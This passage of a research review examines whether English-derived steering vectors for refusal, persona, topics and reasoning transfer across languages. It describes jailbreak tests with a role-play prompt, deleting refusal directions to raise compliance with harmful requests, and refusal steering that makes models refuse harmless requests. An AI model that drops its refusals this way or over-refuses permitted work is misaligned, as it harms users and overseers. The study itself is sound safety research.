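Sentiment vectors appear to differ much less between languages. Laurent and colleagues compared vectors from single languages with a multilingual one, averaging the cosines over all layers. The averages ranged from 0.982 to 0.997 in Gemma 3, and the lowest in any of their three models was 0.937, for Javanese in Qwen 3. If the multilingual vector pools the single-language data, these cosines are probably higher than those between pairs of languages would be. For example, five vectors of equal length with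 pairwise cosines of 0.85 each have a cosine of 0.94 with their average. Even a cosine of 0.85 is well above most of the values for the assistant axis. Pleasantness is a simpler concept than a persona, and vectors from single words leave little room for idiom or style.

### Reading the axes as words

A direction's English component might show up in the words the model associates with it. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average effect of a small change in one layer's activation on the final layer. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at that layer, and a sum of a few token directions can approximate an axis.

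The top token in this sum was "recommendations" for 15 languages, "policies" for 11, "actions" for Burmese and "subsidies" for Swahili. In 30 of the 31 languages it was a plural English noun for something one offers or prescribes, which suggests that the axes share a core meaning even where their cosines are low. The tokens at the role-playing end were mostly Chinese literary words, such as *yongheng* ("eternal"), and German erotic vocabulary.

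Axes extracted from Tamil, Thai and Swahili also read as English words, so English words in such a reading are not evidence that a vector came from English texts. They fit better with Schut and colleagues' observation that models pass through English in their middle layers regardless of the source language.

### Thresholds and steering

Lu and colleagues proposed a safety measure called activation capping. It sets a minimum for an activation's projection on the assistant axis and raises any lower projection to that minimum, so that the model cannot move too far into a harmful role. They chose the minimum from English data. When Yoo and colleagues projected the model's ordinary answers in each language on the English axis, only the English answers were above the minimum. Those in the other 30 languages were below it, and the gap was largest for the rarest languages. Capping at the English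 minimum would therefore alter normal answers in every language except English.

An English component in the axis would produce this pattern, because text in any other language would have a lower projection on the axis, whatever persona the model adopts. Yoo and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that the model is closer to role-play in rarer languages. A pure language effect would lower the projections of ordinary and role-played answers equally, leaving the distance between them unchanged. If the model were closer to role-play, that distance would shrink.

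Yoo and colleagues measured the distance from ordinary answers to the most harmful answers under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. This distance was 0.080 of the typical activation length in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones, so language alone does not explain the pattern. But the comparison covers only eight languages, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The distance along the English axis could also shrink because the Swahili difference points partly in another direction.

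The steering experiment compared the English axis with native ones. Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Niccolò Machiavelli, and combined it with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, including Italian, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They had to translate the jailbreak too, because the model often answered in English when the jailbreak was in English, whatever the language of the request. Without steering, 51.1% of the answers gave clear and useful help with the harmful request. Steering toward the assistant persona lowered this share to 22.9% at the highest strength, and steering away from the persona raised it to 57.7%.

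When steering away from the assistant persona, the native axes produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis, a small but statistically clear difference. When steering toward it, they produced less harmful help at every strength, but the difference was significant at only one, where it was 1.8 points. The English axis therefore had most of the effect of the native axes, even though these languages include some of the least similar ones. A two-point difference is small compared with the 28-point fall in harmful help at the highest strength, but less negligible compared with the 6.6-point rise when steering away from the persona. The judge scored how harmful and how intact the answers were, but not their language, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether they drifted into English.

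### Reasons for a low cosine

A cross-language cosine can be low for several reasons other than English in the English vector. For example, the concept itself may differ between languages. The Chinese assistant axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one. Weak training or a noisy extraction is an unlikely cause, because Chinese is among the most common languages on the web, Qwen comes from a Chinese company, and the Chinese axis was the longest of all 31. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has an additional rule-following side, since Qwen3 models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. "Adherence" was among the words at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. If they are right, the low cosine comes mainly from this rule-following side, which the English vector lacks.

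Translation can also change the concept. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts for the assistant axis, and no native speakers checked the translations. A clumsy Javanese description of a "provocateur" or "virtuoso" may get the model to play a somewhat different character.

The native vector can also be weaker than the English one. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extracted refusal directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik prompts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Earlier work had found these directions nearly parallel across 14 languages, but almost all of those were well resourced. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, indistinguishable from chance. This cosine alone does not show that the English vector is unrelated to refusal in Bashkir.

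The interventions contradict this. Deleting a refusal direction should make the model comply with more harmful requests. Deleting the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 98%, but deleting the Bashkir direction lowered it to 72%. In Tajik, deleting the English direction raised compliance from 92% to 99%, and deleting the Tajik direction had no effect. The model rarely refuses anything in these two languages, so its activations on harmful and harmless prompts hardly differ, which leaves little signal for extracting a direction. The choice of layer also matters, since the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one about five to ten layers later. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so the check is least reliable for Bashkir.

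Even within English, two vectors for the same behaviour can have a cosine close to zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) extracted vectors that make a model admit to using a hint in the prompt. Two difference-of-averages recipes gave vectors with a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Vectors from an optimisation method were perpendicular to both in all three models but steered about as well. A cross-language comparison is therefore informative only if the recipe and layer match, and even then a low cosine does not mean that one of the vectors is wrong.

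### Language, compliance and conciseness

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, measured the language-axis cosine in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). They made each language vector by subtracting the average activation on 260 English sentences from the average on 260 sentences in one of nine other languages. The vector for complying with harmful requests came from 260 harmful and 260 harmless prompts. The conciseness vector came from 540 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair had an added instruction such as "Be concise". They read all activations at the last token before the model's answer and scaled every vector to length 1.

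The average of the nine language vectors is the mean of the other languages minus English, which is the English language vector reversed. This average was close to perpendicular to both the compliance and the conciseness vector at all depths, and these two were close to perpendicular to each other. So neither behaviour vector had a large English component along this axis, although both came from English prompts.

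The one exception was a slightly positive cosine between the language and conciseness vectors in the later layers. The language vectors point away from English, so an English component would make this cosine negative, not positive. The cosine was larger for languages that the tokenizer cuts into more tokens, and Kang and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect text length rather than a shared behaviour. This is plausible because the concise prompts have an extra instruction and a sentence in many other languages takes more tokens than in English, so both contrasts involve length.

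Kang and colleagues then applied the language and behaviour vectors together while the models answered English prompts, each at the layer where it worked best on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the behaviours. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language, their relevance, and either their harmfulness or the reduction in length, so it was low if any of these was low. As a baseline, the models received written instructions to the same effect.

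The language and compliance vectors together scored higher than the written instructions in all four models, with the largest margin in Llama 3.1 70B. The instructions were a weak baseline here, because models often refuse harmful requests however the prompt asks for a direct answer. The language and conciseness vectors together scored lower than the instructions on average in all four models. One of the successful German examples contains "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit", which uses the wrong form of "no" twice. All three vectors together scored higher than the instructions, but the results varied more between languages.

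Separately extracted vectors can therefore work together, and Kang and colleagues suspect that they must be nearly perpendicular to do so, though the evidence for this is preliminary. In Qwen2.5 32B, German and Russian were the only languages in which adding the compliance vector to language steering lowered the score. Their language vectors also overlapped most with the compliance vector in the late layers. An average overlap close to zero can thus hide exceptions in individual languages.

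The success of the combination is weak evidence against an English component, because the language vector was pushing away from English throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language vector had a strength of 4 and the compliance vector a strength of 6. Even if the two vectors had a cosine of −0.3, the compliance vector would have moved the activation only 1.8 units back toward English, less than half of the language vector's push away from it (ignoring that the two act at different layers). A user who adds an English-derived vector to a model that is already writing French has no language vector to offset an English component.

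The cosines reported by Kang and colleagues also don't conflict with those reported by Yoo and colleagues. An English assistant axis with a cosine of 0.41 to its Swahili counterpart could still be perpendicular to every language vector if the difference between the two axes comes from the way an assistant talks in English.

Two behaviours are also limited evidence for a general rule. Compliance and conciseness concern how a model responds to a request, and the model can express both with almost any vocabulary. Slang, humour and politeness depend much more on particular words and phrases, so their English vectors could contain more English. For topic vectors, Schut and colleagues found that part of the difference between languages lay along the language directions.

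## How well English-derived vectors work in other languages

An English-derived vector can work in another language even when its cosine with the native vector is low. The English assistant axis, for example, steered almost as well as such native axes. To find out whether a vector conveys its concept in another language, researchers have to steer the model and examine its output. They have done so for topics, refusal and logical reasoning, but not all of them compared the English-derived vector with a native one, and few recorded the language of the output.

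### Topic words in five languages

Schut and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal", "bouquet" and "thermodynamics", in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word and language, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences containing the word and ten unfinished prompts that the word could complete but did not have to, such as "She took a", which can continue with "bus" or "walk". Native speakers then corrected the texts. They tested Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B.

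Schut and colleagues extracted a topic vector for each word in each language and used it on prompts in all the languages. They added the topic vector at a strength of 5 and a language vector for the desired output language at a strength of 10. They chose both strengths on 50 prompts for five held-out words. They counted a completion as a success if it contained the target word and did not stutter or become incoherent. They tried a range of layers and reported results for the best ones.

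The English topic vectors generally performed best, even better than vectors from the language of the prompt and answer. On average, steering worked at only 20% to 40% of the layers, and the English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models handle concepts in a space centred on English, because vectors from every language should work equally well in a universal space. They also cite concurrent work by Wu and colleagues in which English steering worked about as well as steering in the target language, or slightly better.

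The added language vector makes this experiment a poor test of drift to English. Call this vector, which points from English to the output language, L, and take Dutch as the output language. Suppose that the English topic vector v consists of a pure concept part c and an English component that is s times as long as L and points the other way, so that v = c − sL. Adding both vectors at their chosen strengths gives

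5v + 10L = 5c + (10 − 5s)L

The sum pushes the text toward Dutch unless s is greater than 2, meaning the English component is more than twice as long as the difference between average Dutch and average English activations. Any plausible English component would be too small to matter next to this push. This calculation ignores that the two vectors may act at different layers.

The success criterion could also miss drift to English, because it depends on the target word and not on the language of the surrounding text. Some target words are spelled the same in Dutch and English, so an English sentence about a taxi could count as a success in Dutch.

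The language vector in the experiment may have corrected for a language mismatch in the English-derived vectors, since part of the difference between topic vectors from different languages lies along the language directions. Without this correction, the English-derived vectors might have done worse.

### Refusal in 14 languages, and in three more

A refusal vector is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested such vectors in 14 languages and several model families. Removing the English vector from the activations weakened refusals in all 14 languages, and adding it strengthened them. Vectors from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, so English had no obvious advantage. But removing any of these vectors eliminated nearly all refusals, so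 the test could not show small differences between them.

Without steering, the models complied with 57% to 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B lowered its compliance rate to zero in most other languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues translated all non-English answers into English before a classifier judged them. This is a sensible way to measure refusal, but the verdicts don't show which language the model answered in, since an answer that had switched to English would be judged the same as one in Thai.

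In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more low-resource languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English vector lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

In Ivanova's tests, removing the English vector also worked better than removing the native one in each of these languages. In Bashkir and Tajik the native vectors hardly worked, as the previous section described. In Belarusian the native vector worked well, but the English one worked slightly better, with compliance at 99.8% compared with 95.5%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The Belarusian vector also transferred well to English but poorly to Bashkir. In Bashkir, it closed 13% of the gap between the compliance rate without steering and 100%, while the English vector closed 81%.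 Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree and depends on how reliably the model refuses in the source language.

Wang and colleagues had attributed the transfer to the vectors being roughly parallel in all the languages they examined. Ivanova's results only partly fit this explanation. Of the languages she added, only Belarusian had a vector parallel to the English one at the layer she used, but the English vector also had a clear effect in Bashkir and Tajik. The Tajik vector was closest to the English one about five to ten layers earlier, but the Bashkir vector was not.

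The effect of the English vector depends on how the later layers respond to it. If a model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, a vector extracted from Bashkir prompts will be weak, but the model may still respond strongly to an English vector because it learned that response in English.

### Restoring refusals in African languages

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used an English refusal vector to make models decline harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers. The vector came from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, with no text from the target languages. The method is activation capping, this time on the refusal vector, with a minimum projection of α:

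h' = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the refusal vector scaled to length 1.

The formula suggests a side effect. If a harmful and a harmless request both start below the minimum, both are raised to it and no longer differ along the refusal vector. The model can then distinguish them only by other directions, so it may start refusing harmless requests too. Llama-3-8B refused 96% to 100% of the harmless requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest strength Faruna tried.

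| Language | Harmful requests refused without steering | Change with steering (percentage points) | Harmless requests refused with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | +49 | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | +38 | 10% |
| Hausa | 4% | +51 | 50% |
| Yoruba | 1% | +35 | 24% |
| Swahili | 2% | +11 | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | −10 | 0% |

In Igala, the steered model refused about half of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the concept transferred. In Hausa, it refused 55% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones, so the vector transferred a general tendency to refuse. Faruna's abstract reports an over-refusal rate below 8% for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's rates in Igala (6%) and Yoruba (8%) roughly match that, but at this steering strength Qwen's rate is not below 8% in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Swahili.

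Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, had the highest gains, between 96 and 100 percentage points in the four languages. But Faruna did not measure over-refusal for this model, and a model that refused everything would have the same gains. In a manual check of 128 answers, some from this model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals were remarks about being unsure of the language, so Faruna treats the gains in those models as upper bounds.

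To avoid over-refusal in Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced the refusal vector with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba, but fell by 48 points in Arabic. Igbo, Igala and Hausa were also the three languages in which the average activation on harmful prompts was closest to the English average. Faruna did not count refusals of harmless requests here either. The argument that they were rare is that the feature barely changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts, but by Faruna's own measure the change exceeded the stated limit in Igbo and Igala.

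Other figures raise doubts about how the study counted refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 30% of the harmful Igbo requests without steering, so the gain cannot exceed 70 points, but the paper lists a gain of 80 for the refusal vector. Faruna also attributes the failure in Arabic to geometry, because steering lowered refusals in Qwen2.5-7B even though the model refused only 11% of the harmful Arabic requests without it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the same model complied with only 16% of harmful Arabic requests, and the English vector transferred to Arabic. The two studies used different prompts and methods of recognising a refusal, so the failure in Arabic may be partly due to how refusals were counted.

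### Logical reasoning

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Language models tend to judge syllogisms by whether the conclusion sounds true, a bias known as the content effect. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. This argument is valid, but models often call it invalid. Steering can reduce this bias.

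*Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) applies steering built from English syllogisms to the same syllogisms in nine other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. A classifier trained on English activations first decides whether an argument is valid. The paper's simplest method then moves the activation toward the average English activation for that verdict. The table gives the accuracy in percent for four of the paper's six models.

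| Model | English, before and after | Nine other languages, before and after | Accuracy of the English classifier in the nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 → 97 | 65 → 83 | 87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73 → 90 | 67 → 82 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 92 | 60 → 72 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 → 87 | 58 → 77 | 83 |

The gains are large, but the method differs from ordinary steering. It adds α(C − h) to the activation h, where C is the English class average and α = 1, so it replaces the activation with C instead of shifting it. When the classifier was right, the steered models were correct in 97% to 100% of cases in the nine languages, as one would expect if the activation already contains the verdict. Transfer between languages therefore depends mostly on the classifier. The experiment shows that an English-trained classifier can recognise valid arguments from Spanish or Russian activations,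 and that the later layers can use an English average to produce the answer.

The averages also hide some losses. Mistral's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% in Bengali and from 59% to 50% in Telugu. A model that gives every argument the same verdict would score 50% and have the same content effect as the one calculated from the published Telugu figures, so the English classifier probably put nearly all the Telugu arguments in one class.

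Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small networks on English syllogisms to predict the activation that the model would have if letters replaced the nouns, as in "All A are B". During steering, they blended this prediction into the model's activations. They scored the models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief bias, which is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose logic agrees with common sense and those whose logic conflicts with it. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English, from 47.8 to 85.6 in six high-resource languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

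Fine-tuning also gave a smaller gain in the low-resource languages. Three of the models scored 95.2 in English and 66.9 in the low-resource languages after fine-tuning, and the same three scored 96.5 and 63.8 with steering. This is probably because, as Maraia and colleagues also suggest, the models have weaker representations of logical structure in languages they saw little of in training.

Neither study built a native vector, so neither can tell whether English was a better source than, say, Spanish would have been.

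### What the syllogism studies measured of fluency

Both studies used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of an existing text, to test whether English-trained steering harms other languages. In the earlier study, the simple method raised perplexity on non-English Wikipedia articles by about 2%, and the more complex methods raised it by up to 36%. The increase with the simple method was no larger in German or Russian than in English, which is evidence against a specific pull toward English. But the articles did not include Swahili, Bengali or Telugu, the languages where damage was most likely. The method also appears, from the appendix, to overwrite only the last token's activation, which would hardly change the perplexity of a whole article.

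In the small-network study, perplexity on web text rose by no more than 5% at the best steering strengths and by over 10% at high strengths. The increase was uniform across languages, which Maraia and colleagues take as a sign of no bias toward English.

A small rise in perplexity does not rule out drift to English, however. Suppose that steering moves 2% of the probability at every token to English words. The probability of the actual next token then falls by 2%, and perplexity rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. But when the model writes 100 tokens of its own, the chance that it never picks an English word is

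0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so 87% of such texts would contain at least one. Perplexity hides this because the test text continues in its own language whatever the model would have written. The answers to the syllogisms cannot settle the question either, since in the earlier study a program only searched them for words meaning valid or invalid.

### Two explanations for the English advantage

For sentiment, Laurent and colleagues found that vectors from multilingual lexicons outperform English-derived ones in mid- and low-resource languages. But the English topic vectors outperformed native ones, and the English refusal vector outperformed the native one in Belarusian, though the native vector was also strong.

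One explanation is that the model's concept space leans toward English. As the second section showed, vectors for the same concept in two languages differ only in their interaction terms and noise. If the later layers respond to the English interaction term even when the model writes Dutch, the English vector has an advantage over the Dutch one. The logit lens results, in which English words appear in the middle layers before French ones, fit this explanation. An experiment in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) also fits. It used vectors from 50 parallel questions to push a model's internal processing toward English, which helped smaller models more than larger ones and had the greatest effect in the middle layers.

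The other explanation is that English texts give a less noisy estimate of the concept. A concept spread over more tokens may be harder to capture in an average, and in Llama-3.1-70B the target words of Schut and colleagues average 1.39 tokens in English and between 1.80 and 2.12 in the other languages. In Mixtral, the Mandarin words average 3.52 tokens. The texts in other languages may also be noisier because GPT-4o wrote some unnatural sentences, such as a Dutch one about "live roses", and the native speakers may not have caught all of them.

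In refusal data, harmful and harmless prompts also form more distinct clusters in English than in the other languages tested. Wang and colleagues scored how distinct the clusters are, where higher means more distinct. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The gap was much smaller in Gemma 2 9B, with 0.31 for English and 0.23 to 0.29 for the others. Ivanova found 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and about 0.05 for Bashkir. When the clusters overlap more, the difference between their averages is less certain.

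The noise formula from the previous section limits how noisy the topic vectors can be. The observed cosine between the English and Dutch topic vectors is about 0.8, and the true cosine cannot exceed 1, so √(r_en r_nl) must be at least 0.8, where r is each vector's reliability. If the English vector were free of noise, the Dutch one would have a reliability of at least 0.64. Its cosine with its true direction would then be at least 0.8, and raising the strength from 5 to 6.25 would make up for the loss. So noise may explain a modest advantage for English but probably not a large one, unless it also makes the text incoherent. This estimate assumes that the errors in the two vectors are unrelated.

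Vector length could also produce an English advantage. Schut and colleagues used the same strength for all source languages. If Dutch topic vectors are shorter than English ones, as the assistant axes were in languages with less training text, that strength would steer the model less with the Dutch vectors, and the English vectors could work better even if their direction were no better.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would therefore first scale all vectors to the same length or tune the strength separately for each source language. It would then extract topic vectors from 10, 40, 160 and 640 sentences per word in every language. Each fourfold increase in sentences halves the length of the noise but leaves the interaction term unchanged. If the gap between English and native vectors closes with more sentences, English only gave a cleaner estimate. If the gap levels off above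 zero, something about the languages themselves is responsible.

The remaining gap may arise because the model leans toward English or because it represents the concept poorly in Dutch. A vector averaged over French, German and Mandarin, with the same total number of sentences as the English one, would help to distinguish these causes. If this vector steers Dutch text as well as the English vector does, the advantage is shared by any language the model knows well. If the English vector still steers better, the later layers respond to something specifically English. Repeating the experiment in a model trained mainly on Chinese would not be enough, because Chinese vectors would be expected to do best there under either explanation.

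Part of this test has already been done for refusal. German, Chinese and Thai vectors removed refusals in other languages about as well as the English one did, and all of them raised compliance in Yoruba, where the model's own refusals are weak. This supports the view that vectors transfer well from any language in which the model has learned the behaviour well, although the effects were near their maximum, which could hide a small additional advantage for English. Nobody has yet run the comparison for topics without the language vector. Doing so would also show how often the English vectors make the model switch to English.

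## When the output turns to English

Most of the evidence on drift comes from experiments that push a model toward English on purpose. These experiments add a language vector instead of a concept vector, so they show what an English component could do if it were large enough. Few researchers have steered with a concept vector alone and then checked the language of the output.

### Toward English and away from it

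Srivastav compared the two directions in Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). The language axes came from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences in United Nations documents. A steering strength of 1 equals the distance between the two languages' averages, so it moves the average Chinese activation to the average English position on the axis.

Steering Qwen from Chinese to English was easy. A strength of 2 cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.3% at layer 18 and to zero at layer 20. Steering from English to Chinese was harder, especially at early layers. In one example, a strength of 3 at layer 12 still left the answer in English. Clean Chinese required steering at layers 17 to 23. A strength of 3 at layer 17, for example, gave 94.9% Chinese characters. Srivastav suspects that the model starts to build the grammar of a particular language around layer 12. Steering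 toward Chinese would disrupt that step, while steering toward English would only let the model return to its default. The experiments do not test this explanation.

The Spanish results are less clear. Qwen switched from English to Spanish when Srivastav steered at layers 5 to 7 or 17 to 21, and from Spanish to English mainly at layers 12 to 17. In Llama, more settings turned English into clean Spanish than Spanish into clean English. Srivastav concludes that steering toward English is substantially easier in both models, but the evidence comes mainly from the Chinese results.

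Steering Llama with a strength of 5 at layer 5 turned its Spanish refusal into an English one, which Srivastav takes as evidence that language and refusal are independent. The paper calls the prompt harmful, but it was a quotation about mice that no longer have diabetes, so the original refusal was a mistake. The English refusal added an unrelated warning about child abuse. With a strength of 2 at layer 9, the model also switched to English, but it asked for more context instead of refusing.

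### The fallback to English

When Srivastav deleted the language direction at the last layer, Llama fell back to English, as Qwen had, and the share of Chinese characters dropped from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav attributes the fallback to training data dominated by English, and says the late layers must suppress English when the model writes another language. Deleting a single direction did not fully remove Spanish, so the models probably store language identity in several directions.

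Because of the fallback, a vector could cause drift to English without pointing toward English. For example, a vector from Spanish contrast pairs that weakens the signal for Thai might turn a Thai answer into English rather than Spanish. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Two results do not fit the explanation that Qwen simply falls back to English. Deleting the language direction moves every activation to the midpoint between the English and Chinese averages, and Qwen then wrote mostly English. Steering at strength 0.5 moves the average English activation to about the same midpoint, but at the same layer it produced 98.1% Chinese characters. If position along the axis alone determined the language, both interventions should have produced the same language. Either the rest of the activation also carries information about language, or the activations in chat answers differ from those in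 United Nations documents.

### Why a small push can be enough

Changes about 10% to 40% as long as the activation switched Qwen from English to Chinese at layers 17 to 23. Suppose a strong concept vector adds 40% of the activation's length. If its cosine with the English direction is 0.22, as in the earlier worked example, the push toward English is 0.4 × 0.22, or about 9% of the activation's length. That is close to the smallest change that switched Qwen to Chinese, and switching to English probably takes a smaller one. With a cosine of 0.05, the push is only 2%.

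A single English word can also start a longer switch, and a simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, at each token, that a text in the target language switches to English, and q the probability that an English passage switches back. In the long run, the share of English is

p / (p + q)

If the model has a probability p = 0.2% per token of switching into English and q = 2% of switching back, 9% of the text is English. If steering raises p to 1% and lowers q to 0.5%, the share rises to 67%, though neither probability changes by more than 1.5 percentage points. Steering acts on every token, so it can both start an English passage and prolong it.

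Srivastav's samples include such mixed-language texts. Qwen began one answer in Chinese, reached the name "Bob Dylan" in Latin letters, and continued in English. Another answer began "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy" and stayed in English. With weaker steering, Llama inserted the single word "clarify" into a Spanish question and returned to Spanish.

### Dose and response

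*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* tests how strongly a model must be pushed to keep it in English. Its method changes the activation's own position along the language axis instead of adding a fixed vector:

h' = h + s p v

Here v is the language axis, scaled to length 1, and s is the steering coefficient. p is now the activation's position along v, measured from the average over both languages. The new position is (1 + s)p. Setting s = −1 removes the language component, s = −2 moves the activation to the mirror-image position, −p, and s = −5 moves it to −4p, four times as far out on the other side. The intervention acts on the last two layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

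The text-generation test used 20-word passages from TED talks as prompts, with the first half in English and the second half translated into another language. Llama continued 500 passages per language for 100 tokens each. The table shows the Code-Switching Index, which is higher for text that mixes languages more. Continuations of purely English prompts scored 0.02. Of the two sets of coefficients, one best reproduced the next-word probabilities after an English prompt, and the other gave the lowest index.

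| Second language | Index without steering | Coefficient matched to English | Index | Coefficient with the lowest index | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | −5.0 | 0.03 | −5.0 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | −3.7 | 0.23 | −5.0 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.59 | −3.5 | 0.02 | −4.0 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.81 | −3.6 | 0.04 | −5.0 | 0.01 |

The index fell by between 63% and 99%, but small changes in the coefficient could turn fluent mixed text into repetition. One Russian passage continued with "first year of the first year of the first year", even at the milder coefficient. Such text has a low index because it is all in one language. For Russian and Hindi, the lowest index was below that of ordinary English continuations.

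In Qwen, the best coefficient for Hindi was +5.0, which pushes an activation further in the direction it already leans. The paper's explanation is that the axis with the most variation in that case was not mainly language.

These doses are much larger than an accidental English component is likely to produce at ordinary steering strengths. The prompts were already half English, so a fully Spanish text would probably need a larger dose to switch to English. But the experiment aimed to remove nearly all language mixing, and a much smaller dose might be enough to put an occasional English sentence into a Spanish text.

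### Sudden for a token, gradual for a text

The threshold formula for concept vectors assumes a border between languages that an activation either crosses or does not. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence for such borders. They rotated an activation in small steps without changing its length, passed each version through the next few layers, and measured how quickly the result changed. In some regions it hardly changed, which means the layers draw nearby activations together. Narrow zones of rapid change separate these regions, which they call basins.

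In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin along the directions between the languages, and the English basin was the largest. At each step from English to Chinese, the next token the model would choose was English in the English basin and Chinese in the Chinese basin, so the switch is sudden for a single token.

Over many tokens, the change is gradual because tokens differ in their distance from the border. Finlayson and colleagues added the vector from the English to the Chinese average at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia. The next token was Chinese in 59% of cases, clearly not Chinese in 17%, and neutral, such as punctuation, in the rest. Tuning the strength changed the first two figures to 68% and 11%. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that it landed at the lowest point of the next basin, gave 69% and 11%.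 On other web text, this per-token choice raised the share of Chinese tokens from 75% to 78%. Even with the best strength for each Wikipedia token, the next token was Chinese in only 79% of cases, mainly because some tokens came in the middle of an English word.

If this also holds for concept vectors, a small English component may have no effect on most tokens, because the activation stays in its basin and the later layers correct the disturbance. Drift would begin at the few tokens close to a border. But Finlayson and colleagues steered only away from English, and the size of the English basin suggests that pushing toward English takes less force. They also removed the preceding text when they recorded the choices along the path, whereas in a real Thai answer the earlier Thai words help keep the model in Thai.

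### Drift under a concept vector

The most direct measurement comes from Kialy and colleagues, who found that 10% of completions switched language when they steered with their slang features. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages at six steering strengths, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). More than 95% of completions stayed in the prompt's language in Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and more than 80% did in the other languages.

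If English prompts never produced another language, then roughly 15% to 20% of completions in German, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic must have switched languages to bring the overall rate to 10%. Most of the switching happened at positive strengths, though only two of the six strengths were positive, so the rates for informal steering in these five languages were probably higher still. Kialy and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's informal register.

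The study does not separately report the drift rate at a steering strength of 0, so it does not show how much of the drift came from steering. It scored its random-feature control only for formality, so the control cannot show whether any strong intervention would have had the same effect. The vector also came from three languages, so it was not strictly English-derived.

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift away from the target language. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active when Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B solved a problem in English or Spanish but not when it failed the same problem in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese or Swahili. They then steered the model with these features while it worked in the weaker language. In 37 of 40 combinations of model, test and language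 pair, the share of output in that weaker language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The strength given to each feature was its average activation in English minus its average in the target language, for example Korean. Without a filter, this subtraction would capture the whole difference between the two languages. Song and colleagues therefore discarded the half of the candidate features that occurred in the most answers. Of the 28 features left for English and Korean, only three responded to English words alone ("of", "the" and "to"). The result is good evidence that features from English can be added without drift after such a filter, but not that an unfiltered vector would behave the same way.

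The steering itself had modest effects. On 311 mathematics problems, Gemma's accuracy in Korean rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, a gain of about ten problems. In Vietnamese it rose from 48.2% to 51.8%, but steering with random features gave 52.3%.

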